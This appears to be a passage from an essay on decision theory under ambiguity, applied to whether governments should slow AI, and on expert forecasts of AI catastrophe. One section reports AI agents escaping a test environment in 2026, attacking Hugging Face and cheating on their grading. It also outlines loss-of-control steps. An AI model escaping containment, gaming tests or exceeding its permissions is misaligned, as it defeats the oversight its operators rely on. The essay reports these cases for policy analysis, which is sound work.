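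The answer also depends on what counts as a "case". Farber sometimes means the expected utility under one scientific model, and sometimes an actual outcome, such as the collapse of the world economy. If officials treated the worst and best cases for AI as actual outcomes, proceeding would be worth 100 − 300α and slowing would be worth 80 − 80α. They would then slow AI once α passed 0.09 instead of 0.75. Since α would weight the worst outcome just as a probability does, an official who chose α = 0.5 as a neutral attitude would in effect be giving loss of control a 50% probability.

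### Weighing the priors

Suppose two officials read the same forecasts, and one includes 12% in the set of priors while the other stops at 8%. Under maxmin expected utility, the first would slow AI and the second would proceed. They might disagree about the evidence, or one might just be more cautious, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) addresses this problem by describing beliefs and caution separately.

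In the **smooth model**, a person gives each prior a weight, μ, for how likely it is to be the right one. They work out the option's expected utility on each prior, transform each result with a function φ, and take the weighted average:

V(*a*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(EU(*a*) on prior *p*)

If φ is a straight line, only the average of the priors matters, and the rule is the same as expected utility. If φ curves downwards, an expected utility 10 below average lowers φ more than one 10 above average raises it, so the person dislikes not knowing which prior is right. The curve describes how much the person dislikes ambiguity, separately from the weights, which describe what they believe.

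Under the axioms, people maximise expected utility both when they know the odds and when they bet on which prior is right. A further axiom links the two kinds of bet by treating an ordinary option as a bet on the priors that pays whatever the option would be worth under each. But people can be more cautious when they bet on priors than when they know the odds. In an earlier draft, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) imagine somebody who gives a 20% chance to one expert being the best informed. This person trusts that 20% less than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so acts on it more cautiously.

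To apply the model to AI, suppose the 0.4% prior and the 12% prior each get half the weight, and let

φ(*x*) = −(1/*k*) × e^(−*kx*)

where a higher *k* means more ambiguity aversion. The table shows the sure level of utility that would be just as good as each option.

| *k* | Proceed | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 81.4 | 75.0 |
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 74.9 |
| 0.05 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| 0.1 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
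| Very large | 64.0 | 70.4 |

Slowing becomes the preferred choice when *k* reaches about 0.05. To avoid the doubt about which prior is right, a person with that *k* would give up about 7 of the 81.4 units that proceeding offers on average. As *k* grows, the figures approach those for maxmin expected utility, the extreme case of the model.

The coefficient is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. If every utility in the example were ten times larger, the switch would come at 0.005. The switching point also depends on the weights. If the 12% prior got a quarter of the weight instead of half, the switch would come at about 0.11.

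Those weights are the model's weak point, because they may be as hard to justify as a single probability. Counting every estimate equally doesn't solve this. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) explains why for climate models, which aren't independent because they share data and equations. AI forecasters who read the same papers and talk to one another probably aren't independent either.

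It is also unclear how anyone could settle a bet that "12% was the right prior". In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary options, without such bets. They study the special case in which a person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable about a machine that makes thousands of parts a day, but less so about the first arrival of advanced AI, which will happen only once.

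### Planning for a model that is wrong

Engineers who design control systems, such as autopilots, know that their models are only approximately right, so they look for settings that still work if the model is somewhat wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this approach, **robust control**, into economics. Their paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* uses "misspecification" to mean that a model's probabilities may be wrong in unknown ways, and "ambiguity" to mean not knowing how much weight each model deserves.

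In the version for ambiguity, a person starts with baseline weights μ on the priors. They then imagine an opponent who can choose different weights, ν, to make an option look as bad as possible, but who pays a penalty for moving away from the baseline:

V(*a*) = the lowest value, over all ν, of [Σ ν(*p*) × EU(*a*) on prior *p* + ξ × D(ν, μ)]

D is the relative entropy, Σ ν log(ν/μ), which measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. A larger ξ means a larger penalty for changing the weights, so the rule is close to expected utility when ξ is very large. With a small ξ, the opponent can shift more weight toward bad outcomes.

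The opponent does best by multiplying each prior's weight by e^(−EU/ξ) and rescaling the weights so they add up to 1. This shifts weight towards the priors on which the option does badly. Suppose each end of the AI range again starts with half the weight, and ξ is 20. For proceeding, the weight on the 12% prior rises from 50% to 85%. For slowing, it rises only to 61%, because the expected utility of slowing differs less between the two priors. Once the penalty is added, the two options are almost equal in value.

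This happens because this version of the rule is the same as a smooth model with an exponential φ, where ξ is 1/*k*, as Hansen and Sargent show. They present it as one of the "variational preferences" that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini described in 2006. The key axiom of that family is weaker than certainty-independence. If two options are each mixed half-and-half with a sure prize, changing the prize can't reverse your preference between them, but changing the proportions can.

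A person could also start from a single model and doubt it. The opponent then directly changes that model's chance of losing control. If this chance starts at 6.2%, slowing becomes the better choice when ξ falls below about 470. At that point, the opponent raises the chance to about 11% when the person considers proceeding and to about 7% when they consider slowing. The two thresholds for ξ, 20 and 470, differ so much mainly because the outcomes of proceeding are 300 apart in utility, while its expected utilities at the two ends of the range are only 35 apart.

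Robust control suits someone who has a usable model and wants protection against moderate errors in it. It helps much less if someone doubts that a usable model of advanced AI exists, because every calculation starts from a baseline model.

### Minimising regret

**Minimax regret** compares each option with the best one available. Gilboa and Schmeidler credit the idea to Savage, who suggested it in the same 1954 book as his axioms for expected utility. The regret of an option on a given prior is

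R(*a*, *p*) = (highest EU of any option on prior *p*) − (EU of *a* on prior *p*)

and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

If the true chance of losing control is 12%, proceeding scores 6.4 less than slowing. If it is 0.4%, slowing scores 19.1 less than proceeding. The largest regret is therefore 6.4 for proceeding and 19.1 for slowing, so the rule favours proceeding.

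But regret can also be measured after we learn whether AI is controllable. Someone who slowed AI then regrets losing 20 if it is controllable, and someone who proceeded regrets losing 200 if it isn't. The largest possible regret is now smaller for slowing, so the same rule favours slowing.

The result reverses because the two calculations use different probability ranges. With only two options and two states, minimax regret always favors the same option as expected utility calculated at the midpoint of the range. The range from 0.4% to 12% has a midpoint of 6.2%, which is below the break-even point of 9.1%. Measuring regret state by state amounts to letting the chance be anything from 0% to 100%, which puts the midpoint at 50%, above the break-even point. Like maximin, this second calculation ignores the evidence that the chance is at most 12%.

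The appropriate calculation depends on what a person expects to regret. A minister who expects an inquiry after a disaster may care about regret state by state, because the investigators will know what happened. But they can also ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and the priors matter to that question. Regret state by state is easier to understand as an account of how officials protect themselves than as advice about what is best for a country.

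Unlike most other rules, minimax regret also breaks the axiom that adding an option nobody would choose shouldn't change the choice among the rest. Suppose a reckless race to build AI becomes possible, worth 290 if AI is controllable and −5,000 if it isn't. The largest regret in either state is now 5,000 for racing, 210 for slowing and 200 for proceeding. The rule therefore switches from slowing to proceeding, even though it ranks racing last. It seems odd for a government to speed up AI because somebody has proposed a plan that it rejects, even though defenders of the rule can say that regret does depend on what else was possible.

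### Waiting until every prior agrees

Bewley's rule, which he first circulated in 1986, starts from the thought that a person who doesn't know the odds may have no preference between two options. He dropped Savage's axiom that people can rank every pair of options. In his theory, a person prefers A to B only if

EU(*A*) > EU(*B*) on every prior in the set

When one option is better under some priors and worse under others, the person can't compare them. Bewley therefore added an assumption, called inertia, that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

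In the AI example, proceeding is better on priors below 9.1% and slowing is better on priors above it. Neither option is better on every prior, so the country should stick with the status quo, but it is hard to say what the status quo is.

The status quo could be today's technology, since people live with the AI systems that exist now and building much more powerful ones would be a change. The rule would then favour slowing, because proceeding would have to be better than slowing under every prior, and a single admissible estimate of 12% would be enough to block it.

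The status quo could also be today's pace of development. Companies have schedules, investors have paid for data centres, and new models come out every few months, so development would continue if nobody intervened. The rule would then favour proceeding unless slowing were better under every prior, and a single estimate of 0.4% would be enough to rule out slowing.

Bewley's own definition fits today's pace better. He compares new alternatives with "planned behavior", so turning down a new alternative means carrying on with earlier plans. AI companies clearly plan to build more powerful systems. But his theory is about one person's plans, not a country's. Most of the public never agreed to the companies' plans, and a legislature that has never voted on the pace of AI may have no plan at all. Treating the companies' schedule as the country's status quo gives the companies an advantage that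 the theory doesn't justify.

Inertia alone can't settle whether to slow AI, because Bewley treats it as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. Without it, choosing either of two options that can't be compared would be equally rational. He defends inertia on the grounds that nobody can plan for everything and that sticking to a plan saves a person from constantly reconsidering it. That is a good reason not to rethink a pension every week, but a poor reason for a government to avoid thinking about a decision as large as whether to slow AI.

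Hansen and Sargent describe another way to choose when the priors disagree. A person's underlying preferences rank two options only when all the models agree on the ranking, and a second set of preferences, which ranks every pair of options, guides what they do. If the second set followed maxmin expected utility, the country would slow AI out of caution, whatever its status quo was.

### Why the rules disagree

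The table below puts the results side by side. For the regret rules a lower number is better.

| Rule | Proceed | Slow | Favours | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 6.2% | 81.4 | 75.0 | Proceeding | A best guess above 9.1% |
| Maximin | −200 | 0 | Slowing | A slowdown with a worst outcome below −200 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 64.0 | 70.4 | Slowing | A range that ends below 9.1% |
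| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 81.4 | 75.0 | Proceeding | α above about 0.75 |
| Smooth model, *k* = 0.01 | 79.9 | 74.9 | Proceeding | *k* above about 0.05 |
| Minimax regret over the priors | 6.4 | 19.1 | Proceeding | A range with a midpoint above 9.1% |
| Minimax regret by state | 200 | 20 | Slowing | A slowdown that costs more than 200 if AI is controllable |
| Bewley's rule | – | – | The status quo | A range entirely on the other side of 9.1% |

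The rules disagree largely because they use different parts of the range of probabilities. Maximin and regret by state ignore the range, and both favour slowing by a wide margin. Maxmin expected utility uses only the top of the range, so its case for slowing depends on whether the range should extend to 12%. A single forecaster whom others consider careless could therefore determine the result. The smooth model and robust control reduce this problem because they can give little weight to an estimate that few people trust.

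The rules also assume that the country must choose one option or the other, but real slowdowns come in degrees. Suppose that a half-slowdown has an expected utility halfway between proceeding and slowing on every prior. Expected utility at the midpoint prior still favours full speed, and maxmin expected utility still favours the full slowdown. But minimax regret over the priors now favours about a quarter of the full slowdown, and the smooth model with *k* = 0.05 favours about half. For people who accept either of the last two rules, unknown odds are a reason for compromise.

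### Choosing a rule

One way to choose a rule is by what the decision-maker knows. Someone who can list the possible outcomes but knows nothing about their probabilities has a case for maximin. Someone who can also defend a range of probabilities, but no weights within it, can use that range in maxmin expected utility, alpha-maxmin or minimax regret over the priors. Someone who can defend weights can use them in the smooth model. Expected utility is enough for someone who trusts those weights as much as they would trust the odds of a lottery.

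This narrows the choice, but the three rules for a range without weights still disagree about AI. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms support the most cautious rule, which judges every option by its lowest expected utility. The doubtful axiom is uncertainty aversion, which favors hedging. Liking hedges makes sense, but it is less obvious why someone who likes them should follow this rule even when the options don't hedge each other. The axioms have to hold across all possible choices, so accepting uncertainty aversion also has consequences for choices in which there is nothing to hedge. Someone who finds those consequences too pessimistic can reject the axiom.

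Heal and Millner defend this way of arguing. They think people should revise axioms whose consequences are unacceptable. They use this to argue against requiring Savage's axioms everywhere, but it also counts against the cautious rules. Someone who finds it absurd to give up a million units of benefit because of a one-in-a-billion danger has a reason to reject maximin, even if it seemed natural at first. Heal and Millner conclude that reasonable people can disagree about whether ambiguity aversion belongs in policy. If they are right, both slowing and proceeding are permitted in the running example.

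But people can easily choose a rule because it gives the answer they already wanted on AI. A better test is whether they would use the same rule, with the same degree of caution, for new medicines, nuclear power and other technologies with disputed dangers. Anyone who sets α at 0.8 for AI and 0.3 for a new drug needs to explain the difference. Farber suggests that an oversight agency could set benchmark values of α and review departures from them. Officials would then find it harder to adjust their pessimism to suit a decision they had already made.

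## Are the chances of an AI catastrophe unknown?

The range in the running example, from 0.4% to 12%, comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The low end is the median answer among "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections and wars. The high end is the 75th percentile among AI experts. Better evidence might narrow the range enough for the decision rules to agree. But if nobody can justify even a range, most of the rules can't be applied.

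### How far apart are the estimates?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a forecasting tournament that they call the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust its numbers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

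Researchers who publish at leading AI conferences give higher figures. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, the median chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents said 25% or more. Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of the people who started its 2023 survey finished it, so dropouts can't have biased the answers much, but this doesn't rule out bias from the absence of people who never started.

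The newest figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the survey, which asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel's overall medians, shown below with the earlier results, come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

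| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Panel, AI experts | May–June 2026 | Death of over 10% of people, by 2100 | 5% |
| Panel, superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Death of over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2.4% |

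These medians are for different events. AI Impacts would count a takeover by AI systems that left most people alive, but the other two projects wouldn't. Some definitions of catastrophe are much broader. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one.

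The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity seem to have moved closer together. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance at 12% by 2100, and its superforecasters at about 2%. The institute had different participants in 2026, so the change may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from the audience at a Harvard event was between 40% and 60%, on a question much like AI Impacts'. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known people, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who puts the chance below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.9%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel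 Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable.

### Why the numbers may be guesses

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't act on a probability unless someone can justify it. Insurers justify theirs with past cases. To estimate a driver's chance of an accident, they look at how often drivers of the same age in the same city have had one. Those drivers are the **reference class**. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. We can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

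A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. Some forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, we can't infer from it whether people could control the machine.

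Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster might still appeal to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record would hardly reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, penalizes each forecast by the square of the gap between it and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to something whose real chance is one in a million. It almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty will be 0.01², or 0.0001. On an ordinary question, the penalty for a forecast of 60% is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. That difference of 0.20, which may come down to luck, is 2,000 times the penalty for the estimate that was 10,000 times too high.

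They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million. But the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely, and the penalty is infinite if something happens after a forecaster gave it no chance. Unsure forecasters therefore have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

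A direct check would need far fewer questions. One could take the events a forecaster put at 1% and count how many happened. If none of 300 independent events did, the forecasts were probably too high, because that would occur only about 5% of the time if 1% were correct. But nobody has 300 settled forecasts about AI catastrophes, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over. The argument about track records therefore depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

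Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often become AI researchers believing that AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. They mention that forecasters could be underestimating the risk too, but set this aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. Even if they are right about the burden, that is not evidence that the real chance is lower than estimated. Experts do sometimes err in the other direction. In a memo on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts were underestimating what language models could already do.

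### Can precedents or forecasting records help?

Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents even if the whole doesn't. AI systems already beat people at chess and Go. Some have pursued their goals in ways nobody wanted; one program that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted all of it. And more capable species, including humans, have driven less capable ones to extinction. Tokson suggests estimating the chance of each part and multiplying the results.

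Multiplying the estimates for each part of a catastrophe works if each one assumes that the earlier parts have already happened, but it makes the range much wider. If each of three parts has a chance between 10% and 50%, the chance of all three is between 0.1% and 12.5%. Tokson's examples are also mostly cases in which something went wrong, and an estimate should count the cases in which nothing did. So the examples give forecasters something to reason from, but not a precise probability.

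Asking experts for probabilities works best on a narrow part of the problem, such as epidemics caused by people. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists for its biological memo, the median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. These experts could draw on past outbreaks and laboratory work, which provide much more evidence than anyone has about a takeover by AI.

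Tokson's other reply is that governments already regulate dangers they can't quantify exactly, such as pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on how the question was worded, so at most one wording produced a majority. The share was also 51% in the later survey.

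Forecasters have also defended their numbers. Anyone who calls the risk "negligible" is making an estimate, and a vague estimate is harder to check. With numbers, people can track how opinion changes as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. If people are repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, that is a reason to trust them less about its effects.

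The last argument would be stronger if the groups that disagree about catastrophe also disagreed about the next few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the two groups mostly expected similar progress, and on one question their central forecasts for 2030 were statistically indistinguishable. Their short-term records may therefore be too similar to show which group to believe about the rest of the century, though they may still help identify individuals with poor judgement.

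### One premise, opposite conclusions

Both sides of this argument accept that nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such estimates, partly because a democracy must give its citizens reasons they can't reasonably reject. Tokson concludes that governments should use maximin, a rule that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also defended for some catastrophes.

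Neither conclusion follows from the premise alone. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI companies may carry on unless somebody justifies stopping them. Tokson assumes that a meaningful chance of catastrophe justifies protection. There was the same dispute about Bewley's rule, over what counts as the status quo.

Each side also relies on the kind of knowledge it says is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. As one reader commented on their essay, uncertainty "cuts both ways", and people who can't estimate the risk can't easily know what would increase it. Tokson needs to know that the risk is more than trivial, because otherwise his rule would apply to any imaginable disaster, and he relies on the experts' estimates to show that it is.

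Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. In the running example, slowing AI fails Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement because it loses 20 if AI is controllable. Proceeding at full speed fails the reader's requirement that a policy do good if the risk is high.

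### Which estimates belong in the set of priors?

A set of priors falls between a single best guess and total ignorance. For the three-colour urn, Ellsberg told people how many balls were red, which fixed the limits of the set. We have no comparable information about AI, so somebody has to decide which estimates to take seriously.

That decision can determine the answer. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to work out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The table shows what two of the decision rules favour in the running example, depending on which forecasters an official listens to. As a simplification, it treats all their estimates as chances that AI is not controllable.

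| Estimates in the set | Range | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret over the priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both medians, 2022 tournament | 0.38–3% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Both medians, 2026 panel | 2.4–5% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Superforecasters' median to experts' 75th percentile, 2022 | 0.38–12% | Slow | Proceed |
| Both sides of the adversarial collaboration | 0.12–20% | Slow | Slow |
| Well-known individuals | 0.01–99.9% | Slow | Slow |

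The third row is the range in the running example. With this range, one rule favours slowing, but only because the range pairs one group's median with another group's 75th percentile. The range in the last row is far wider. If the chance of losing control is 99.9%, proceeding has an expected utility of −199.7 and slowing has one of about 0.1, almost the same as their worst outcomes. Including everyone's estimates therefore makes maxmin expected utility very close to maximin.

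An official could drop the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, but this excludes people for being in a minority, and one of them might be right. A better method is to ask what each estimate is based on and leave out those without a good basis. Both 0.01% and 99.9% are hard to defend by that standard, since either would require far more knowledge than anyone seems to have, but it is much less clear how to choose between 1% and 10%.

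Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest a way to produce better estimates. One team would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and independent insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The United States already has insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Separating the two jobs should make people less likely to mistake a vivid story for a probable one. The procedure is partly meant to address deep uncertainty, because Carpenter and colleagues think there are many possible harms from AI that no one has thought of yet. But the underwriters would still have to guess the chances of unprecedented events.

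Averaging the estimates instead of choosing a set of them still requires a choice, because different kinds of average can favour different options. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The break-even point in the running example is about 9.1%, so the median favours proceeding and the mean favours slowing. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration have an ordinary average of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks each group is equally likely to have the right number, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks in multiples, so that going from 0.1% to 1% is as big a change as going from 1% to 10%.

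Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one. An average of informed guesses doesn't show that the odds are known, but it is probably still better than one person's guess, and a follower of Savage who needs a number could reasonably use it.

Another problem with both the average and the range is that most forecasters take into account what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. A government deciding whether to slow AI needs separate estimates of the chance if it does and the chance if it doesn't. The 2026 panel comes closest to providing these. Its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans. But these estimates don't isolate the effect of a government slowing AI,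 because progress might instead be slow because the technology has hit its limits.

It is also hard to combine the two scenarios into one figure, because that requires knowing how likely each one is. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute once reported a figure as the probability of rapid progress, but it had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description.

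### Why hard-to-analyse risks look worse

The lack of evidence may itself push estimates up. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, asks what happens when two dangers seem equally plausible but only one is easy to study. Suppose you give each a 10% chance of being a major threat. If researchers can study the first properly, they will probably find that it isn't, and you will stop worrying. You can't learn much about the other, so you stay at 10%. You end up more worried about the danger you understand less, although you began equally worried about both.

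According to Garfinkel, climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperature changes, but people who study AI takeovers depend on rough analogies and on present systems that may be very unlike future ones. This weaker evidence can make people more worried, and he doesn't call that a mistake, because someone who can't investigate a danger can't rule out that it is worse than it looks. Better-informed people will probably later think that person worried too much, but the person couldn't have known that at the time.

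A commenter objected that 10% is too high for a first impression. If 99 of 100 such dangers each turn out to have a 1% chance of destroying humanity and the last one is certain to destroy it, the right starting point is about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the few most plausible dangers. His example was overpopulation, which many serious people feared in the 1960s and 1970s.

When evidence can't change people's estimates much, their starting estimates matter a great deal. Garfinkel notices that some people seem to start near 50% and ask for a reason to think AI won't kill everyone, while others, including him, start low and wait for an argument to raise their estimate. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between forecasters who have read the same papers.

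Ambiguity-averse people may count their uncertainty twice. If an estimate is 10% largely because nobody understands the danger, it already reflects some of that ignorance. Before adding extra caution because the odds are unknown, they should check whether their best guess is already cautious.

### Do the 2026 incidents narrow the range?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test graded them and how to cheat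 on it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr.

The 2026 panel and AI Impacts' latest survey both collected their answers before these events, so neither can show how the events changed expert opinion. Several researchers have spoken out since. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In interviews with the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at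 10% or more.

These people aren't a representative sample, as Palisade admits about its own interviews, and many of them were already worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But that is an opinion about policy, which people with very different estimates of the odds could share.

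A catastrophic loss of control would require AI systems to do things their operators didn't want, get past the safeguards, keep their power once people noticed, and use it to cause permanent harm. The July breach shows that the first two can happen, at least during a test. It is much weaker evidence about the last two, because the agents seem to have been trying to beat a test rather than gain lasting power.

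Evidence can also make everyone more worried without bringing their estimates closer together. Suppose a breach like this was one and a half times as likely if advanced AI is uncontrollable as if it is controllable. Someone who had put the chance of an uncontrollable AI at 20% should raise it to about 27%, and someone who had put it at 0.12% should raise it to about 0.18%. The gap between them grows by about 7 percentage points.

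The gap would shrink if sceptics had thought a breach very unlikely and worried people had fully expected one, because only the sceptics would have much reason to change their estimates. But sceptics might also have expected breaches, along with a strong response to them. Some of the institute's 2026 panellists predicted that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If the breach leads to better safeguards, it might reduce the risk.

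The adversarial collaboration also suggests that no single event of this kind will settle the matter. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 1 point of their 20-point gap. The breach makes estimates close to zero harder to defend, especially if they relied on AI systems staying where people put them. It is much less useful for choosing between 3% and 12%, which decides whether to slow down in the running example.

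## How much delay does expected utility alone support?

People who reject ambiguity aversion can still want to slow AI. In the running example they only need a best guess above 9.1%, and the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%. But the example assumes that slowing always prevents the catastrophe and that the country chooses once and learns nothing along the way. Without those assumptions, expected utility can support anything from no delay to more than a decade, depending largely on what people achieve with the extra time.

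### What a delay has to change

Suppose AI would be uncontrollable if the country proceeded, and let *r* be the chance that slowing averts the catastrophe. If the slowdown fails, the country ends up at −200, just as if it had proceeded. Then

EU(slow) = (1 − *p*) × 80 − *p* × (1 − *r*) × 200

When *p* is 12%, slowing is worth 46.4 + 24*r* and proceeding is worth 64, so slowing is better only if *r* is above about 73%. Even someone who accepts the highest estimate in the range should therefore prefer to proceed if they think a slowdown has only an even chance of working.

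A cheaper slowdown doesn't need to work as often. If slowing costs *c* when AI turns out to be controllable, it is worth doing when

*r* × *p* × 200 > *c* × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the expected harm the slowdown prevents, and the right side is its expected cost. The table shows how high *r* has to be for two costs.

| Chance that AI is not controllable | Slowdown that costs 20 | Slowdown that costs 5 |
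|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 6.2% | Never worth it | 38% |
| 12% | 73% | 18% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% |

Delay has no value of its own here. If a country waits a year and nobody uses the time to make AI safer or to find out how dangerous it is, *r* is zero and the year is a pure loss.

### Waiting to learn

A delay can also give people time to learn whether they need it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed the value of waiting to learn in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to build on a piece of wilderness. Building would destroy the wilderness permanently, but a planner who waits can still build next year. If the planner will know more by then, waiting has an extra benefit called **option value**, which a calculation based only on today's averages leaves out. Henry showed that such calculations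 lead people to make irreversible choices too often. Neither result requires the planner to dislike risk or ambiguity.

In the running example, suppose a one-year pause loses 5 units of value if AI is controllable, and the best guess is that there is a 6.2% chance it is uncontrollable. If nobody learns anything during the year, the country faces the same choice afterward and has lost about 4.7 on average. But if researchers use the year to develop a test that always detects an uncontrollable system, the country can proceed if the system passes and slow down if it fails. Pausing then has an expected value of 89.1, compared with 81.4 for proceeding at once.

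A test that never raises a false alarm would justify the pause if it caught at least 38% of uncontrollable systems. This is the same 38% as in the table, because detecting the danger in time is worth as much here as fixing it. But at a best guess of 2.2%, even a perfect test wouldn't justify the pause.

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner learns by waiting. With AI, some of the most useful information may come only from building more capable systems and studying them. If so, stopping early preserves the option to proceed but produces little of the knowledge that would make that option valuable.

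The prospect of learning can also be a reason for less caution now. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich modeled people who must decide how much to consume of something that may be toxic. Cutting back now leaves them more room to respond if the news is bad. But being able to respond also makes the future less risky, which weakens the case for cutting back now.

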